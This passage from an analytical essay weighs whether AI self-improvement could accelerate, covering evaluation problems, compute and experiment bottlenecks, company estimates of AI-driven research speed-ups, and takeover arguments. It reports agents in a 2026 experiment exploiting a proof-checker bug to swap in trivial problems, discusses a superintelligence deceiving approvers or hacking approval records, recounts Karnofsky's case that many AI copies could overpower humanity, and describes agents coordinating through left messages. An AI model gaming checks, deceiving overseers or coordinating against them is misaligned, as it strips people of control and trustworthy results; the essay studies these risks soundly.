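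### Four ways to predict better

Benthall's main argument is about prediction, which he considers part of every kind of intelligence, including skill at improving oneself. If a system can't make itself much better at prediction, it can't set off an explosion alone. He lists four things that determine how well a Bayesian agent predicts:

| Factor | Limit, according to Benthall | What a system could still do |
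|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | A perfect Bayesian update | Get closer to the perfect update |
| Speed of its calculations | The hardware | Write faster programs or get more hardware |
| Prior | No way to improve it intelligently without data | Learn from earlier tasks what to expect in new ones |
| Data | No fixed limit | Search, ask questions and run experiments |

Only data have no fixed limit, and a system can't gather data just by modifying itself. Benthall concludes that concern about AI should shift to who stores data and who can access them.

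This is a good argument about a computer sealed off from the world, which, by the data processing inequality, can't gain information about its surroundings by rewriting its own code. But it gives little indication of how far a real system is from the limits on accuracy and speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. The limits existed throughout but were too far away to prevent this. Part of the gain may have come from better training data, which would support Benthall's emphasis on data. Some components are also close to their limits. For example, rewriting a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

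Benthall's claim about the prior is true by definition, because he counts anything an agent learns as data, but what an agent learns from one task can serve as its prior for the next. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. An agent that knows nothing about the bag and considers every bias equally likely has to see about seven heads in a row before it gives the next toss an 89 per cent chance of heads. An agent that has already tested hundreds of coins from the bag needs to see only two. Its original prior hasn't changed, but it learns about each new coin much faster.

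The claim about data is also weaker when the system isn't confined to a sealed computer. An agent with internet access can look for records, write to people and pay for measurements. AI research needs even less contact with the outside world, because a researcher can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, all on a computer. A system with enough computing power could therefore produce much of the data it needed to improve AI, although it would still need physical experiments to get data about cells or bridges.

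### Designs, culture and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind describe three routes by which AI could improve AI, and compare each with a way that human abilities grew.

One way a system could improve itself is through better designs, such as new network architectures, training methods and chips. These correspond to genes, but an AI could edit its own design far faster than evolution changes a genome. Design changes could help with some of the limits already discussed. For instance, a better training method might leave a model with fewer disconnected pieces of knowledge or let it learn more from the same text.

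A system can also improve by accumulating data and tools, much as humans do through culture. When a system writes a proof, a program or a useful note, later systems can use it without repeating the work, and developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero improved by training on games it played against itself, while its design stayed the same.

Division of labour is the remaining route. A group whose members specialise needs fewer resources to do the same work, and can use what it saves to add members and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, no matter how many books he owned. They are unsure how much this will matter for AI. Today's specialised agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and groups of them benefit mostly from working in parallel.

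Weak versions of the self-improvement loop already exist. AI systems tune the settings for training other systems, search for better network architectures and help lay out chips. In each case people still choose the goal and decide which results to use.

### The evaluation problem

A system that changes itself needs a way to tell whether each change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Nobody knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level quickly and reliably. Existing tests measure separate skills, models soon reach the top scores, and people can't check superhuman work fast enough.

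Trying more changes makes a faulty test more dangerous. Suppose one change in every thousand exploits a bug that gives it a perfect score. A system that tries ten changes will probably never find one that does this. A system that tries 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^5000), and will pick it over every genuine improvement. Even without bugs, the top-scoring change usually looks better than it is. If the changes' true effects and the test's random errors follow bell curves of equal width, about half of that change's apparent gain will be error.

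Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which this happened. A group of AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automated proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheats.

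A system could avoid relying on tests by proving that a change is beneficial before making it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. But it needs complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Proofs are more practical for small components with an exact specification, such as a sorting program, than for goals that lack one, such as becoming better at science.

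One could also judge a system by its results in open-ended work, such as the scientific discoveries it makes. These results are harder to fake, but successes are rare and take a long time to confirm, so self-improvement would be slow. The difficulty of evaluation therefore both slows self-improvement and makes it less reliable. With a bad test, the process might stall or produce a system that is very good at the wrong task.

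### Does AI research get harder?

In other fields, further improvements often take more and more work. Chips have improved at a roughly steady rate since the 1970s, but in 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think AI research probably follows the same pattern.

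They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's 2024 critique of the idea of a technological singularity to argue that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Hyperbolic growth, shown in the last row of the table on recalcitrance, speeds up so sharply that intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In real systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that, producing an S-shaped curve. This is a strong objection to a literal singularity, but it doesn't establish how high the curve will rise before it flattens, so a system could still become far more capable than people.

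Genewein and colleagues respond to the problem of harder research by pointing out that a company could easily add artificial researchers. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, while running 18 times as many copies of a program requires only more computing power or more efficient software. They estimate that each year spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply the number of copies a company can run by about ten each year, so an 18-fold increase would take about 15 months. Without the growth in spending, it would take nearly two years.

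But AI research may get harder much faster than chip research did. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each year, algorithms became about three times as efficient while the leading companies' research staff and computing power roughly tripled. If so, companies had to triple their effort every year to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. The 18-fold increase in effort for chips took about half a century.

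The pace of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop mathematically and includes the delay before a better AI makes research more productive, since developers must first train, test and deploy it. If every round made the system 20 per cent better, it would be 8.9 times as good after a year of monthly rounds, but only 1.44 times as good if each round took six months.

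### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to the final training of models, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If progress depends this heavily on experiments, a company with a million artificial researchers might find most of them waiting for computing time.

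Suppose researchers on a project spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for training runs. If an AI did the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project would finish only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the project's speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get.

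But a better researcher might also need fewer experiments. If the same AI chose them well enough to need only a third as many, the project would finish 4.6 times as fast. Economists would ask how well good judgement can substitute for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham's group suggests that companies could give different teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

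Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their full value. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that improvements in pretraining methods raised efficiency by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

smaller of (algorithmic efficiency, training computing power) × training computing power

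With computing power fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capability until it reaches 100. After that, the company can raise it further only by building more data centres. If the world is anything like this, AI systems that do research would speed up progress for a while, and then it would return to the pace at which data centres are built.

Companies can often pay for that construction with revenue from better models, which adds another feedback loop. This loop is slower because it needs factories, power and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

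People can also be the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's software. Anthropic could remove this constraint by letting AI review the code, but people would then know less about what the system had changed.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

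return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year. The capability gain from better algorithms is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

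The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. There was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. If the fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the gain per point smaller still, but they expect that gain to increase as models improve.

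Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and they list estimates that differ widely. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing by much more than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. So the calculation is weak evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

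A weaker loop still speeds up progress. On the figures above, each gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56 times as large, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. The company would still need ever more staff and computing power to keep up the pace, but it would get more than twice as much progress from them as it would without the loop.

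The acceleration might also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in tasks where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Even AI research includes some work that is easy to check and some that is not. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that process's computing power to zero, training would still need half the original total, and progress would stop until somebody improved the other process. AI may also remain poor at setting research directions, although the evidence on this is changing. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

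### Measurements from inside one company

The best evidence about the loop comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up AI development. Outsiders rarely see the data that could show this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

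In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement in a task to no human involvement. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and did nothing fully autonomously.

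These figures are self-reported. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, mostly from July. It had its own model, Claude, investigate how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks but the slowest ones still need people, progress may hardly speed up.

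Counting code has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers more than doubled their output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Staff surveys are weaker still. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

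A direct measure of progress shows a smaller effect than most of these numbers suggest. In the technical report for its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated 1.7-fold, which is short of a doubling. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its own estimate on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports these results:

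| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 report | 1.7 times as fast |
| METR, using Anthropic's index of test results | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic staff, in informal polls about their own work | Up to 12 times as fast |

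METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku report's because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR regarded the staff polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty about that figure. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already cancels out the benefit of AI researchers. It doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. By the earlier calculation, a loop well below the threshold could eventually produce a speed-up of about this size. (The two results aren't fully independent, since Cunningham also works at METR.)

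The measurement also has problems. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in broader abilities. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. METR relied on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in the published report. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would increase the risks by helping other developers go faster. Both points are reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement.

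According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the review and has no confidence in that forecast.

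## How much would the need for experiments slow a far more intelligent system?

An AI company can run many of its experiments on computers, but a new drug has to be tested in laboratories and clinics. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives rough times for each stage: days to weeks to make a compound, weeks to months to test its toxicity, years for clinical trials, and decades to observe the long-term effects. A system that thought a thousand times faster than any chemist would still have to wait for the results of these tests and trials.

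### "Thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he quotes a story about the first smarter-than-human AI. The AI takes over the internet's unused computing power, works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building nanotechnology.

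Kelly objects that the story confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading every paper ever published, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Simulating a cell doesn't remove the problem, since someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace. Kelly expects a superintelligence to speed up science, but not to produce results at once.

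Luuk argues similarly that Archimedes, one of the finest minds in history, could not have discovered relativity. He lacked algebraic notation, calculus, centuries of planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. But only the observations and the experiment required observing the world. People developed algebra and calculus largely by reasoning, and a mind that thought fast enough might have done the same alone.

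These are good arguments against a revolution in two days, but they have little bearing on what a superintelligence could do in five years. Kelly gives no figure for the longer period.

### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did give a figure, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns and asked how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists his five limiting factors:

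- the speed of the outside world, because experiments take real time
- the need for data that nobody can generate instantly
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems
- people, who may resist a change or whose part in a process nobody can remove
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but he thinks intelligent systems will eventually find ways around most of them, though not around the laws of physics. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such claims, quotes his estimate that AI could speed up biological discoveries at least tenfold, so that the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He is describing a system that does everything a biologist does, including planning experiments, rather than one that only analyses data.

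A tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve if experiments take as long as they do now. By Amdahl's law, a ten-year project that includes six years of trials would still take at least six years. The rate of discovery could still rise tenfold if laboratories ran ten times as many projects at once. But much of biology builds on earlier biology, so fitting a century of progress into a decade would also require less time between one discovery and the next. Amodei calls his essay's predictions educated guesses.

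Some readers think the estimate is too low. Amodei assumes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors will limit the speed of progress. One reader replied that AI could put far more intellectual labour into removing a bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into any subject, and asked how anyone could be confident that it would find no way to speed up progress. Another pointed out that Amodei himself credits the biggest advances in biology to broad new tools for measuring and intervening. That reader expected humanlike robots to make experiments at least ten times as fast.

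Robots of that kind may be some way off. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, says robots aren't close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Even a perfect robot could not make a tumour grow faster, but it could work all night and run many more experiments at once.

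### How much does it help to choose better experiments?

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, has tried to put the argument in numbers. In his model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are useful. It tests them one at a time, and a test takes equally long whoever runs it. The agent's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, it picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a useful one with probability r. Altogether,

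chance of picking a useful hypothesis = b + (1 − b) × r

Luuk calls an agent with b = 0.9 superintelligent and one with b = 0.1 regular. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the regular agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. Its lead grows as useful hypotheses become rarer:

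| Share of useful hypotheses | Tests per success, b = 0.1 | Tests per success, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

In this model, the speed-up is at most 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. A more intelligent agent saves time only by avoiding tests that a less able agent would waste. If a test takes 100 days, even an agent with perfect judgement needs 100 days for each success.

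Luuk then simulated agents that have to make a series of discoveries. Each simulated world contains 100 hypotheses that might help, mixed with a varying number of duds that never do. Some hypotheses become testable only once the agent has confirmed others. He ran six scenarios 100 times each and measured how long the agents took to make every discovery open to them:

| Scenario | Time per test | Duds per real hypothesis | Known at the start | Total time, b = 0.1 | Total time, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
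|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 70% | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 1 | 9 | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 100 | 9 | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

An agent with perfect judgement (b = 1) needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario without approvals and 9.4 in the digital one. The gap comes almost entirely from Luuk's inputs, though he presents the result as a hard limit on the speed of progress. He made each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, and the agent needed about nine tests in both scenarios.

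Whether 902 units is a long time depends on the unit. If a unit is an hour, a physical test takes about four days, and the superintelligent agent does in 41 days what takes the regular agent a year. If a unit is a day, the same work takes the superintelligent agent 2.7 years and the regular agent 24 years. Slow experiments can therefore delay an agent a great deal and still leave it far ahead of its rivals.

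Luuk also uses the first two scenarios to pose a dilemma for people who expect a very fast takeover, by which he means at most a couple of weeks. Superintelligence gives little advantage when the remaining work is easy, and although the advantage grows when duds make the work harder, this is mainly because the regular agent wastes more time. The superintelligent agent goes from about 12 tests to 13. Someone who predicts both a huge advantage and quick results has to explain how the search can be hard while the tests are fast. Luuk grants that this is possible on a computer, so the dilemma applies mostly to plans that need new physical technology. The dilemma also doesn't rule out a fast disaster in the easy case, where even a modestly intelligent agent would finish soon.

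### Making a fast agent wait

In the scenarios with approvals, Luuk delayed tests of the ten hypotheses on which most others depend, so that each test took 20 times as long as usual in the digital world and 5 times as long in the physical one. The digital delays made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower but the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that compulsory delays are especially effective against superintelligent systems.

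The delays add more time for the regular agent, about 56 units against 41 for the superintelligent agent. They are a larger share of the superintelligent agent's total only because it spends so little time on everything else, and it still finishes in about a third of the regular agent's time. Delays therefore do little to help people overtake such a system, but they do give people time to notice it. For example, if a machine can prepare a dangerous action in one hour but approval takes ten days, people have those ten days to object.

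Luuk therefore recommends that governments and companies focus more on what AI systems are allowed to do and know than on how intelligent they are. He proposes having different people carry out each step of a critical action, requiring approval through dedicated hardware, imposing compulsory waiting periods, and strictly limiting access to dangerous knowledge. He calls the general idea putting "physics in the loop" and thinks it matters most for digital systems, which otherwise have no natural delays.

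The simulation can't show that such approvals would work, because no agent in it can bypass one, however intelligent. A real system might deceive the person who approves its actions or break into the software that records the approval. Luuk answers that the system would need to find a flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that each of these depends on how people have built the safeguards. He accepts that if every safeguard has a flaw that a superintelligence will find, only giving it the right goals would help. He also expects commercial pressure to weaken approval requirements, because they slow useful work too.

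### Where the ceiling of nine comes from

The number nine comes from Luuk's scale. Because b can't exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one at 0.1. He also tested an agent he calls naive, with b = 0.009. Compared with that agent, the ceiling is 100, and the superintelligent agent was 55 times as fast in the physical scenario. Nobody has measured b for human scientists, so we can't tell from the model which comparison is closer to the truth.

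The scale also overstates the weaker agent's ability. With b = 0.1, it goes straight to the best hypothesis once in ten tries, whether there are ten possibilities or 10^33, the figure Luuk cites for the number of drug-like molecules. No human chemist can pick the best of 10^33 molecules that often. In a harder search, people's b would presumably fall, and if a machine's fell less, its lead would grow and would not be capped at nine.

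A version of the limit holds even without the scale. If 19 of every 20 ideas that scientists test are wrong, then choosing ideas better can make finding correct ones at most 20 times as fast when ideas are tested one at a time, because every success needs at least one test. But this assumes the tests stay the same, and a more intelligent agent could change them.

A far more intelligent system could design a quicker test. If a project needs nine successful tests in a row, at 100 days each, an agent that first spent 200 days developing and checking a ten-day test would finish in 290 days instead of 900. Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis that needs testing. This is true, but the 200 days include time for that. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. He calls the fixed test time the model's strongest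 assumption.

A far more intelligent system could also get more from each test. If one of 1,024 samples contains a toxin, checking them individually takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the samples shows which half contains the toxin, and repeating this finds the sample in ten tests, provided the toxin is still detectable when diluted. In Luuk's model, each test gives a yes or no about a single hypothesis. He argues that richer tests would add little because a system that chooses its tests perfectly already wastes none. But richer tests might confirm several necessary facts at once, which would reduce the minimum number of tests needed.

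A less intelligent agent can make up for its disadvantage by running more tests in parallel. When one hypothesis in ten is useful, Luuk's regular agent has a 19 per cent chance of success with each test. If it runs 22 independent tests at once, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in the first round (1 − 0.81^22), compared with 91 per cent for the superintelligent agent running one. The weaker side may therefore catch up if it owns more laboratories. Luuk adds that parallel tests don't shorten an experiment whose outcome takes years to appear, and that running thousands of tests takes money and permission. That supports his emphasis on who controls the equipment.

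Finally, all of Luuk's agents work from the same list of hypotheses and end up with about the same discoveries, so the model can't represent a superintelligence thinking of something nobody else would. The model comes from a single-author preprint, and Luuk says that it illustrates his framework and doesn't describe real AI systems. Two of his conclusions hold up well because they hardly depend on the simulation. An unavoidable wait sets a minimum time for any agent, and compulsory delays take up a larger share of a fast agent's time. The model doesn't establish how much faster than people a superintelligence could do science.

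### An enzyme system in other people's data

The enzyme discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows that AI can already speed up the search of existing data. Anthropic's new biology group asked Claude to search a database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. One copy found a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

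Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If it would have taken a month, Claude was about 34 times as fast. But people had already sequenced all the DNA, and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Claude's contribution was to recognise the larger system around it.

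The first evidence that the repeats do anything also came from other people's work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team looked at data from an experiment published in 2022, in which other scientists had recorded the RNA present while a virus called SA1 infected bacteria. Those scientists had not been studying ART, but their data showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNA molecules again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the system's function is still unknown.

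Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who recently finished his doctorate, belongs to the University of Copenhagen group that had already studied the system for four years. He says the group made the discovery first. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022. He says the group identified the RNA molecules from the same 2022 experiment, more than a year before the announcement. He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

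Mestre told CNN that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the six authors are senior experts in the field. Outsiders can't tell how much of the discovery was Claude's own.

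Whoever deserves the credit, both groups say they found the RNA molecules in data that others had collected for another purpose. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people leave much of their evidence unused, and a system that can read everything quickly should find more such cases. But the data may not show what ART does. Anthropic's scientists now have to look for that in the laboratory, where experiments can go no faster than bacteria and viruses multiply. If this takes two years, cutting a month's search to a day will have shortened the project by about 4 per cent.

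### Shapes without crystals

Computation has gone much further in predicting the shapes of proteins, one of the feats in the story Kelly mocked. Working out a shape in a laboratory can take months or years, because researchers often have to grow a crystal of the protein and scatter X-rays off it. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence, usually within minutes or hours. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, more than a thousand times the number of laboratory structures AlphaFold had learned from.

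Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes this as the solution of the protein-folding problem. But AlphaFold predicts the final shape, not how the protein folds, and some of its predictions are unreliable, so researchers still check the ones that matter. For many purposes, though, they no longer need to do the experiment. Luuk's model holds the time for each test fixed, whereas AlphaFold cut that time from months to minutes, without choosing better tests.

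AI systems have since moved on to designing new proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14 in tests by two outside laboratories. Anthropic published the results itself. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that some of the designs attached several times more tightly than the best published before. This is fairly close to the first steps of Kelly's story, in which an AI designs proteins and orders them from laboratories. The laboratories still had to make and test every design, and a protein that attaches to its target in a test tube is far from being a working drug or a nanomachine.

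AlphaFold could replace many experiments because it had decades of laboratory results to learn from, the same physics shapes every protein, and anyone can check a prediction against a known structure. These conditions rarely all hold in medicine. For example, nobody has comparable records of how a new kind of drug affects people over ten years, and collecting the first such records would take ten years.

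## Could a system with these limits still cause a catastrophe?

A new kind of drug may need ten years of trials, but many ways of doing harm need no new discovery. Luuk, who argues that slow experiments would hold back even a superintelligence, also describes two routes to disaster that don't depend on inventing anything. An agent can follow know-how that people already have, or it can simply get control of something dangerous. He combines all three routes in one sum, with intelligence I, knowledge K and control C each on a scale from 0 to 1:

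competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

The first term stands for discovery, the second for following known procedures and the third for access alone. A system with little intelligence (0.1) but nearly all the relevant knowledge and control (0.9 each) scores 1.79 out of a possible 3. A perfectly intelligent system with the same knowledge but very little control (0.1) scores only 0.28.

In the formula Luuk chose, control multiplies every term, and raising intelligence from 0 to 1 never adds more than half to the total. Because these are his assumptions, the formula can't prove that control matters most. But the distinction between the routes is useful. In the case he calls a disaster waiting to happen, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and only a narrow barrier of permissions keeps an agent from using it. Scarce data and slow experiments hardly matter here, because an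 agent that gets past the barrier has nothing left to discover. The number of such things and the strength of the barriers around them depend on the world's weapons and infrastructure, and can't be worked out from a theory of learning.

### Many copies of an ordinary mind

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with only roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or confine everyone if enough of them worked together. He leaves aside why they would want to.

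His argument depends on how much cheaper it is to run a system than to train it. A developer who has just finished training a model still has the computers, and can use them to run copies:

copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

If training takes 10^30 calculations and each copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year, the developer could use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

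The estimate depends heavily on the cost of running each copy. One critic pointed out that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, cost about 3,000 dollars a task in an expensive setting. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing as in the example, the developer could run only about 300,000, enough for a large organisation but far too few to rival humanity in numbers. But at the rates of improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware and algorithms, running a copy would become a thousand times cheaper in under five years. Another critic doubted that anyone could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, but still thought a takeover was plausible with fewer.

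The limits on data and sensing apply to every copy of a model. The copies also start with the same knowledge, unlike three hundred million people, who have learned different things from different lives. If one copy has a blind spot like the Go program KataGo's for rings of stones, they all have it, and an opponent who finds it can exploit it in every copy. But the copies can pass on what they learn much faster than people can.

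Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would coordinate, which is hard for agents that can't see what the others intend. A copy that wrongly expected the rest to join in would expose the plan. There is now some evidence that agents can coordinate without permission. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing separate agents on the same computer-security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used what it had left. But they were trying to complete the challenge, which is very different from pursuing a common plan against humanity.

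### What would an AI still need from people?

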